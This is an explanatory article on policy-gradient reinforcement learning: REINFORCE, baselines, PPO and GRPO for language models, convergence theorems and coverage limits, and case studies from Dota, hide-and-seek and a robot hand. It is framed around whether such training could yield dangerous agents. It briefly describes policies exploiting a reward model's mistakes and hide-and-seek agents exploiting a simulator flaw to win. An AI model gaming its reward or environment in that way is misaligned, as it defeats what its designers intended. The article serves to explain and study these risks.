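# Policy-gradient reinforcement learning as a route to dangerous agents

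## What is a policy-gradient algorithm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward, rather than from examples of correct behaviour. Policy-gradient algorithms are a family of reinforcement learning methods that start with an adjustable rule for choosing actions (now nearly always a neural network), run it, and then change its parameters so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. The basic version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Researchers have used two of its descendants, PPO and GRPO, to train game-playing programs, simulated robots and large language models.

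People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether this kind of training could produce an agent that causes a catastrophe, meaning large and irreversible harm to humanity that people can no longer stop. Much of the disagreement is about how the training works, such as what information reaches the network's weights.

### A corridor with a charger

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with a battery charger on square 5 and a ditch on square 1. It starts on square 3 and moves one square left or right at each step. The robot's controller is the *agent*, the corridor is the *environment*, and each move is an *action*. Reaching the charger earns a *reward* of 1 and everything else earns 0. One run from the start to the charger or the ditch is an *episode*.

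The *return* is the total reward that an episode yields, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Counting from step $t$,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the charger in two moves gives a return of 0.9, and a dithering route of four moves gives 0.729. With $\gamma = 1$ both routes count the same.

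The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, maps what the agent observes (here the number of its square, the *state* $s$) to the probabilities of its actions. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, which are the weights if the policy is a neural network. The robot picks each move at random using these probabilities, so it sometimes goes left and sometimes right, and this is the only way it can find out what either move leads to.

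### The REINFORCE update

Training looks for parameters that make the expected return high. Write $\tau$ for a whole trajectory (the squares and moves of one episode), $R(\tau)$ for its return, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of that trajectory under the current policy. The expected return and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, are

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

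Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course on training language models, points out the obstacle. A learner can sample trajectories from $p_\theta$ by acting, but it can't sample from $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$, which isn't a probability distribution. The way round it is a line of calculus. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and therefore

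$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

This is an average over trajectories, and anyone can estimate an average by running some episodes.

One more simplification does a lot of work. The probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each move, and the environment's probability for each resulting state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$. The rest have a gradient of zero and drop out, so the learner needs no knowledge of how the corridor works. Since a move can't affect rewards that came before it, the return from that move onward can also stand in for the return of the whole episode:

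$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

REINFORCE is the algorithm that runs episodes, computes the quantity in the brackets and moves the parameters a little way along it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the update for a single parameter as

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

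with a learning rate $\alpha$, a reward $r$ and a baseline $b$ (zero, for the moment). He proved that, with one learning rate for all parameters, the average update is proportional to the true gradient.

If the corridor has only three squares and the robot starts in the middle, one move settles the episode. The policy has two parameters, a raw score or *logit* for "right" and another for "left". The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Both logits start at 0, so each move has probability 0.50. The robot samples "right" and earns a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of "right" is one minus the probability of "right" for the "right" logit, and minus the probability of "left" for the "left" logit, which gives (0.5, −0.5). The update multiplies this gradient by the reward and the learning rate, both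 1, and adds the result to the logits. The logits become (0.5, −0.5), and the probability of "right" rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

If the reward had been 2, the same calculation would have given 0.88. If it had been 0, nothing would have changed, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.27. The reward therefore only scales the gradient. It sets the size and sign of the step, while the network and the sampled action determine the line along which the parameters move. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, likewise writes the gradient of several training methods as a coefficient times the gradient of a log-probability. In supervised fine-tuning, where a network imitates chosen texts, the coefficient is always 1, and in PPO and GRPO it comes from the reward. The reward is not an input to the network unless a designer chooses to include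 it.

The update also uses evidence only from actions that the agent sampled. Suppose the middle square has a lever that gives a reward of 100, and the policy pulls it with probability 0.001. The true gradient takes the lever into account, but a batch of 100 episodes will contain no pull about nine times in ten, and then the update is the same whether the reward is 100 or −100. The probabilities of untried actions still change, but those changes contain no information about the reward the actions would have produced. In the worked example, "left" fell from 0.50 to 0.27 without the robot ever going left, because the probabilities must sum to one. In a neural network, the same weights serve every situation, so an update from one square can also alter behaviour on another.

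### Baselines, advantage and the critic

REINFORCE's gradient estimates are correct on average, but individual estimates are noisy. In the three-square corridor, the true gradient is (0.25, −0.25). Half the time, the robot goes right and the estimate is (0.5, −0.5), which is twice the true gradient. Otherwise it goes left and earns nothing, so the estimate is zero.

If we subtract a baseline of 0.5 from the reward, the weight is 0.5 when the robot goes right, and the estimate is (0.25, −0.25). When it goes left, the weight is −0.5 and the gradient of the log-probability of "left" is (−0.5, 0.5), so the estimate is again (0.25, −0.25). Because both actions give the same estimate, the baseline removes all the noise in this toy case, though in real tasks it only reduces it.

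Subtracting a number from the reward looks like cheating, but the average update stays where it was so long as the baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent sampled:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A baseline can also stop updates from favouring the worse action. If "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives a reward of 2, plain REINFORCE makes "left" more probable every time the robot tries it, since 1 is a positive weight. Williams noted that with two actions, a baseline anywhere between the two rewards makes every update move towards the better action.

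What would a good baseline be in a longer task? The *policy gradient theorem*, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved, helps to answer this:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and $d^\pi(s)$ weights each state by how often the policy visits it (counting later visits less if returns are discounted). The formula does not contain the derivative of $d^\pi$, even though changing the policy also changes which squares the robot reaches. It is therefore enough to sample states by following the policy. Replacing the unknown $Q^\pi$ with the observed return gives REINFORCE.

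The natural baseline is then $V^\pi(s)$, the policy's average return from state $s$. The difference $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. $V^\pi$ is not known in advance, so many algorithms train a second function, the *critic*, to predict it from experience.

Suppose the robot in the five-square corridor moves at random, with no discounting. Its chance of reaching the charger is 0.25 from square 2, 0.50 from square 3 and 0.75 from square 4. A critic that has learned these values can score each move immediately by adding the reward just received to the value of the new square and subtracting the value of the old one. A step right from square 3 scores 0 + 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25, and a step left scores −0.25. If the robot moves left at first but still reaches the charger, the critic gives the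 leftward moves negative scores, whereas REINFORCE without a critic or baseline credits every move in the episode. Williams found the episodic version of REINFORCE especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that happened.

The critic slightly loosens the rule about evidence, because its estimate for square 4 may be based on other episodes or on squares that look similar. The update still weights only the moves that the agent made.

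### PPO

REINFORCE uses a batch of episodes for one step and then throws it away. Taking many steps on the same batch is tempting, but the data come from the old policy, and as the new policy drifts away from it the steps can become destructively large. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed an objective that takes away most of the incentive to drift:

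$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the probability of a sampled action under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data. It starts at 1, and a value of 1.3 means that the action has become 30 per cent more probable. $A_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with 0.2 a typical value for $\epsilon$, and the minimum picks the more pessimistic of the two products. Four cases show how the pieces interact:

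| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Minimum | Push on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | up |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | down |

When a good action has already become 30 per cent more probable, or a bad one 30 per cent less probable, the minimum is a constant and its gradient is zero. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains and moves it back. Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the probability can move, because other samples change the same weights and can shift it further. When Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, the version with neither clipping nor a penalty scored below a random policy on average, largely because of one task.

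In practice PPO also trains a critic alongside the policy, and it may add a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the policy keeps exploring. It is still a policy-gradient method. At the first step on each batch all the ratios are 1, so the gradient of the clipped objective equals the ordinary policy gradient with advantages as weights.

### How a language model becomes a policy

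A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. This has the form of a policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment simply appends that token to the text. An episode is one complete answer. There is usually no discounting, and the reward typically comes at the end, from a grader. The grader may be a *reward model*, a second network trained on human preferences, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code.

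One can also treat the whole answer, rather than each token, as a single action. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. If every token carries the same weight, the two descriptions therefore yield the same gradient. The gradients differ when a critic assigns different credit to different tokens, as in PPO.

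For language models the critic is a burden. It is typically another network about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* adds that it may be hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. GRPO dispenses with it. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

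$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a checker scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), and the model writes four answers, one of which is right. The mean score is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If two answers are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

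Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. A lone correct answer, for example, counts for more than either of two correct answers would. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports a proposal to drop the division for this reason, but also a reason to keep it, since a hard question with a single success may be the very one worth learning from.

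GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a false start that the model later repaired, the tokens in the false start also get +1.73. *DeepSeekMath* also tries a variant that scores each step of the reasoning. The original version of GRPO adds a *KL penalty*, which lowers the objective as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. The penalty matters most with a learned reward model, whose mistakes a policy can exploit. Developers often omit it when an answer checker supplies the reward, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in training a model to solve mathematical problems with tools.

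*DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratios were still 1 and clipping had no effect. Its algorithm was therefore REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline, plus a rescaling and a KL penalty.

### Model-free training, and the network it trains

Each of these algorithms is *model-free*, where "model" means a model of the environment, not a language model. A model-based algorithm predicts what the environment will do and plans with those predictions. In the corridor, it would learn that a step right from square 3 leads to square 4 and that a second step right leads to the charger, and it would choose the first step by looking ahead to the second. REINFORCE has no model of the environment and doesn't need one, because the terms describing the environment dropped out in the derivation.

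The meaning of "model-based" has shifted somewhat over the years. Williams also counted estimates of the reward to expect from each action as a local kind of model, and he observed that REINFORCE doesn't keep even those. By his standard, a critic might make PPO partly model-based. In current usage it doesn't, because a critic predicts only the future return and doesn't predict the next state or search through possible futures. A language model trained with PPO or GRPO is a slightly odd case, because the effect of each token on the text is perfectly predictable, but the training algorithm doesn't use this to look ahead.

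"Model-free" describes the training algorithm, which is a rule for changing weights, not the network it produces. Williams' results cover any learner that draws its outputs from an adjustable, differentiable probability distribution, and he extends them to networks with loops, which can carry information from one time step to the next. The same update can therefore train the two logits of the three-square corridor, which plainly can't plan, or a network with billions of weights and a long memory. The larger network could learn to predict its environment internally and choose actions based on those predictions, but the update rule doesn't guarantee this. We therefore can't tell whether a network plans just from knowing that its training algorithm is model-free.

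The two also differ after training. Developers usually run the finished network with fixed weights and no critic, and it can keep acting without receiving any reward. In a language model, many of the abilities in those weights were there before reinforcement learning, because it starts from a base model that has already learned to predict a vast amount of human text.

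## What do the theorems guarantee?

Policy-gradient algorithms need only a differentiable policy and a way to run and score episodes, as the derivation of REINFORCE showed. The program that computes the score doesn't have to be differentiable. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) counts this flexibility among the methods' attractions. REINFORCE is therefore about as general as a learning algorithm gets, in that it can be run on almost any task, but this doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything.

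For neural networks, the theorems usually guarantee only that training approaches a *stationary point*, a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the expected return is zero. This guarantee requires the expected return to vary smoothly with the parameters, the gradient estimates to be right on average and not too noisy, and the learning rate to be small enough.

The gradient is zero at the best policy, but it can also be zero at terrible ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the gradient is zero for a policy that never reaches a rewarding state, because small changes to the policy never change the return. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy.

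### Convergence in a table

The stronger theorems mostly concern *tabular* policies, which keep a separate logit for every action in every state, like the robot's two logits in the three-square corridor. Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent converges to the best policy for tabular softmax policies. They assumed exact gradients (so no sampling noise), a small learning rate, and training episodes that can start in any state. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, but *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gap to the best return after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

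The gradient for a single logit makes the assumptions easier to understand:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;A(s,a).$$

As in the policy gradient theorem, $d(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$. The product is near zero if the policy hardly ever reaches the state, if it hardly ever takes the action there, or if the action is no better than the policy's average. In the first two cases, there may still be something to gain from the action.

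The condition on starting states keeps $d(s)$ from becoming too small. If every episode starts on square 3 of the five-square corridor and the robot nearly always turns left, $d(4)$ is tiny and learning about square 4 almost stops. Starting some episodes on square 4 keeps $d(4)$ above a fixed minimum. How much this helps depends on the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there. If the best policy spends 20 per cent of its time in a state where 1 per cent of training episodes start, the coefficient is at least 20. If training never starts in that state, the coefficient is infinite. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether plain softmax gradient ascent still finds the best policy in that case.

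Ordinary language-model training breaks this condition because episodes start at the prompt, never partway through an answer. Treating the whole answer as one action formally satisfies the condition, since the prompts are then the only states. But this moves the difficulty into $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, because the right answer is now one of an astronomical number of actions.

Learning is slow when $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is small, even with exact gradients. In the three-square corridor with a learning rate of 1, a robot that starts with a 0.001 probability of going right needs about 500 gradient steps to raise that probability to 0.50. If it starts at one in a million, it needs about 500,000.

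Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how bad this can get. They built a chain-like environment with at most three actions per state. The policy starts out uniform, episodes start in every state equally often and the gradients are exact, so the learner has none of the obvious handicaps. For a discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.96 and a large enough number of states $|S|$, getting the average shortfall in return down to 0.07 still takes at least

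$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the rewards matter.

The learning time grows along the chain. For each main state, it is at least roughly the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps to learn, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, the one two places after that 5.6 million, and the one two places after that 13 billion.

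This is a worst case built by hand, and it applies to the plain gradient. The *natural policy gradient* rescales the update according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In a softmax table, the rescaling cancels both $d(s)$ and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, so each logit moves in proportion to the action's advantage. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this version comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps, however many states there are. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, and 20,000 steps are enough to come within 1 of the best. Li and colleagues think the contrast helps explain why PPO, which is related to the natural gradient, works better in practice than the plain method.

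That comparison needs some caution, because the theorem assumes the learner knows the exact advantage of every action in every state, but a real learner has to estimate these advantages from samples.

### A combination lock

Imagine a lock that opens after 20 binary choices, with a reward of 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. The chance of success depends very steeply on how good the policy is at each step:

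| Chance of the right choice at each step | Episodes per success, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 |
| 60% | 27,351 |
| 70% | 1,253 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |

A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. Until the first success, every reward is zero, so neither plain REINFORCE nor GRPO updates the policy. A batch of 1,000 episodes has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a success. A policy that chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time at each step succeeds about 120 times in a batch of that size, and each success makes all 20 right choices more probable.

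Exact gradients wouldn't solve the random policy's problem, because its gradient is about 25,000 times smaller than that of the 90 per cent policy. Agarwal and colleagues proved a similar result for a chain of states with four actions each and a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the right action a probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient and many of the higher derivatives are exponentially small in the length of the chain.

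They also note that other algorithms can learn the chain from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. Those algorithms deliberately explore places they have little data on, and their position in the chain shows how far they have progressed. The lock would be easy for them too if it clicked after every right choice. Without that feedback, no method can beat trying the combinations one after another, which takes about half a million attempts on average.

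The top and bottom rows of the table differ in *coverage*, which is how much probability the starting policy already gives to successful behaviour. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage as the expected number of samples needed to see one optimal answer, averaged over prompts. A smaller number means better coverage. The random policy scores about a million and the 90 per cent policy about 8.

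### How the base model limits training

A language model starts reinforcement learning with whatever coverage its pretraining gave it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that predicting the next token improves coverage as a by-product, and that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. Coverage matters just as much for *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N answers and a grader picks the best, with no training involved.

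Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separated two costs, the number of answers that the grader scores and the number that the model has to generate. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability that the ideal policy gives an answer and the probability that the base model gives it. (The ideal policy here is the one with the best reward after a KL penalty for moving away from the base model.)

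They proved that any algorithm that learns about answers only by sampling them must, in the worst case, generate a number of answers on the order of this coefficient or of an exponential in the inverse of the penalty's strength, whichever is smaller. The only way to avoid this is to have the grader score a sizeable share of all possible answers. The proof uses a problem with one good answer hidden among a great many. The learner can either try parameter settings blindly until one makes that answer likely, or sample the base model until the answer turns up.

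The grader's workload doesn't have to grow in the same way. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that generates many answers but has an answer scored only if it differs enough from earlier ones. They describe PPO's exploration as passive, because PPO scores whatever the current policy produces and has no explicit mechanism for seeking novelty.

The theorems also show why long answers are hard. A model can be within a factor of 2 of the ideal probability at every token and still be off by a factor of $2^H$ over an answer of $H$ tokens. The random policy on the lock is off by a factor of 2 at each choice and by about a million overall. With an extra assumption about the form of the ideal policy, an algorithm that explores from partial answers needs good coverage only at each token, not over the whole answer.

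*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies the limits of policy gradients when each question has a single right answer. If the base model gives that answer probability $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can raise it to $1-\epsilon$ using a number of scored answers roughly proportional to $1/\alpha + 1/\epsilon$, which is close to the best any method can do. If the base model is no better than random guessing, $1/\alpha$ is $k^N$ for an answer of $N$ tokens with $k$ options each. The paper calls this the base model barrier, and in the worst case no method that scores only finished answers can avoid it.

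Scoring the partial answer after every token gets past this barrier, because the number of scores needed then grows only linearly with the answer's length. In the lock example, the learner would hear a click after each right choice and make at most 20 wrong guesses before it knew the combination.

Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) a probability of 0.20 and a decent answer (reward 0.95) a probability of 0.60, and spreads the remaining 0.20 thinly over thousands of worthless answers (reward 0). The average reward is 0.77. In one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1, each logit changes by the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The best answer's logit rises by 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046 and the decent answer's by 0.60 × 0.18 = 0.108. The average reward rises to 0.783,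 but the probability of the best answer falls to 0.194.

Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which this slide goes much further. The base model needs at most 6 samples per optimal answer, yet under REINFORCE the best answer becomes exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to become nearly optimal, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the best answer has almost vanished.

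Their solution is to keep resetting the reference copy to the most recent policy, which allows a strong penalty without tying the model to its starting point. They proved that, with these resets, simplified versions of PPO and GRPO reach near-optimal policies, and that the amount of training required depends on the base model's coverage.

The positive results in these papers are for simplified models, in which training adjusts a final layer on top of fixed features. They don't cover training that changes the whole network, where practice on easy problems might make the right answers to hard ones more probable. This limitation matters for any argument about behaviour that training never samples, including catastrophic behaviour.

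The limits also depend on the starting network. Making a skill reliable takes far less training if the base model shows it in one answer out of eight than if it shows it in one out of a million. The theorems don't restrict which skills take little training, and better pretraining can add more skills to that group, including dangerous ones.

### PPO on paper and PPO in code

Clipping in PPO was meant to make it safe to take several steps on each batch. Schulman and colleagues called doing so with the plain policy-gradient objective "not well-justified". Two studies by overlapping teams later examined whether PPO works for the reasons its designers gave.

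*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the quantities in the theory with what the algorithms computed. The gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, the critics failed to fit the true value function, and the objective the algorithm optimized did not match the true reward landscape. According to the summary in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), the gradient estimates got worse as training went on and as tasks became harder, and the critic reduced noise only marginally compared with having no baseline. The agents still learned. A noisy estimate can point toward higher reward on average, but the theory doesn't explain why these estimates were good enough.

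*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which explicitly limits how far each update may move the policy. It found that most of PPO's advantage came from code details that the algorithm's description barely mentions or omits. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PPO did about as well in these experiments without clipping, and TRPO matched PPO once it had the same code details.

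This seems to contradict Schulman and colleagues' finding that their version without clipping or a penalty did worse than a random policy. The most likely explanation is that some of the extra details, such as gradually lowering the learning rate, also keep the updates small. If so, keeping the updates small matters more than how it is done.

Some of these details look minor but can make the critic learn the wrong values. If a time limit stops the robot on square 4 of the corridor, the episode is over, but the square is still worth 0.75 to a policy that moves at random. Code that treats the time limit like a fall into the ditch records a value of 0 instead. The same survey cites a catalogue of 37 such details that a programmer needs to reproduce PPO's results on Atari video games.

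Theory has since moved closer to the algorithm that people run. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, proved a convergence theorem that includes clipping and the repeated use of reshuffled data. They treat PPO as ordinary policy-gradient ascent with extra steps that become less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. In the version with exact gradients, after $M$ batches with $K$ steps on each, the smallest gradient met along the way satisfies

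$$\min\,|\nabla J|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta M K} + \frac{\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2}{6},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial shortfall in return, and $R$ and $G$ are constants that depend on the task and the policy. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second is the price of reusing old data. It disappears if $K = 1$, and otherwise only a smaller learning rate or fewer steps per batch will reduce it.

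The theorem still describes a simpler algorithm than standard PPO, one that clips the ratio the same way for good and bad actions. Its version for sampled data assumes a critic with bounded error, but Ilyas and colleagues found that critics fit badly. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a comparable result for a PPO variant that helps a controller plan, again using exact averages instead of samples.

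Both results guarantee only a small gradient. Before training starts, a random policy on the 20-choice lock already has a squared gradient of about $10^{-11}$, so it counts as nearly stationary even though it opens the lock only once in a million attempts.

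## What have these algorithms learned in games and robots?

Researchers have used PPO to train agents that beat the world champions at a complex video game and agents that beat several champion drone pilots. The best-known results date from 2019 to 2023. All of these agents started from random weights, without the head start that pretraining gives a language model. Like the random policy on the 20-choice lock, they might hardly ever have succeeded by chance, so researchers had to find ways to give them useful feedback much sooner. The agents also needed a lot of practice, nearly all of it in simulators.

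### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, or *hero*, sees only the parts of the map near their own team's units and buildings, and gathers gold to buy equipment. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play it. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the system chose an action every 0.133 seconds, so each hero took about 20,000 actions per game, whereas a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves.

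The policy was a network with about 159 million weights and a memory that carried information from one step to the next. Five copies of it controlled the five heroes. A reward only for winning would have given a single score for 20,000 actions, so the team used a *shaped reward*, which also gives credit for intermediate progress such as collecting resources. They wrote it at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and found it important for successful training.

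The agent trained through *self-play*, with the current policy playing against itself in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the rest. One side wins every game, so even two beginners produce some winning play to learn from. The opponents also improve as the agent does.

PPO coped with long delays between actions and rewards in Dota. A discount factor of 0.9993 gives the agent a horizon of about 1,400 steps, or three minutes of play. When Berner and colleagues lengthened a skilled agent's horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes, it won more often. Dota with a shaped reward is evidently unlike the worst case that Li and colleagues constructed, in which learning time grows extremely fast as rewards move further away.

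In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 per cent excluding the 3,140 that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them.

The system played a reduced version of Dota, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules set the order in which heroes bought items. At every step, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, whereas a human has to read the screen and click around the map to get the same information.

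OpenAI estimated that the agent played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months, by running many games in parallel. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would play for a little over three years in total, so the agent had more than 10,000 times as much practice. An earlier version, with about 10,000 years of practice, lost to professionals in 2018. OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to eight times more training compute.

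The agent needed some of that experience only because the team kept changing the network, the reward and the supported parts of the game during training. A new agent trained from scratch with the final settings took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and it won over 98 per cent of games against the original. If experience scales with compute, the new agent still needed nearly 9,000 years of play.

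PPO needs so much experience partly because it learns poorly from reused or old data. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. Data only a few minutes old also slowed training considerably. The final system therefore used each sample about once, in batches of up to 2.9 million time steps.

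### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gave agents much less guidance on how to play than Dota's shaped reward did. It used PPO and self-play to train teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Agents were penalized for leaving the play area but got no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

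After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them in place to build shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Within 10 million more, the hiders had started dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent propel itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, and any box it was gripping moved with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

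This is good evidence that a simple reward can produce skills that the designers neither described nor foresaw. The agents had to find each trick by chance before PPO could reinforce it, and competition helped by making new tricks worth finding. Fewer of the stages appeared when the training environments varied less. Halving the usual batch size made little difference to the number of games needed, but runs with a quarter or an eighth of the usual size never converged.

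### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

A real robot wears out and can't practise for thousands of years, so Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained their policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on a real five-fingered hand. An ordinary solver program worked out the moves to solve the cube, and the policy carried them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. The policy received reward for getting closer to the next position, plus 5 for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. PPO training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

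No simulator exactly reproduces a rubbery hand and a slightly springy cube. The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, which varies properties such as friction and size during training so that the policy can't rely on any one value. Akkaya and colleagues automated this with a program that starts with a single value for each property and regularly tests the policy at the edge of the current range. The program widens the range if the policy does well there and narrows it if the policy does badly.

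They measured the effect on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions. The table gives the average number of targets, out of a maximum of 50, that each policy reached before it dropped the block or ran out of time:

| Training environments | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, about 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, about 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
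| Automatic ranges, longer and larger run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

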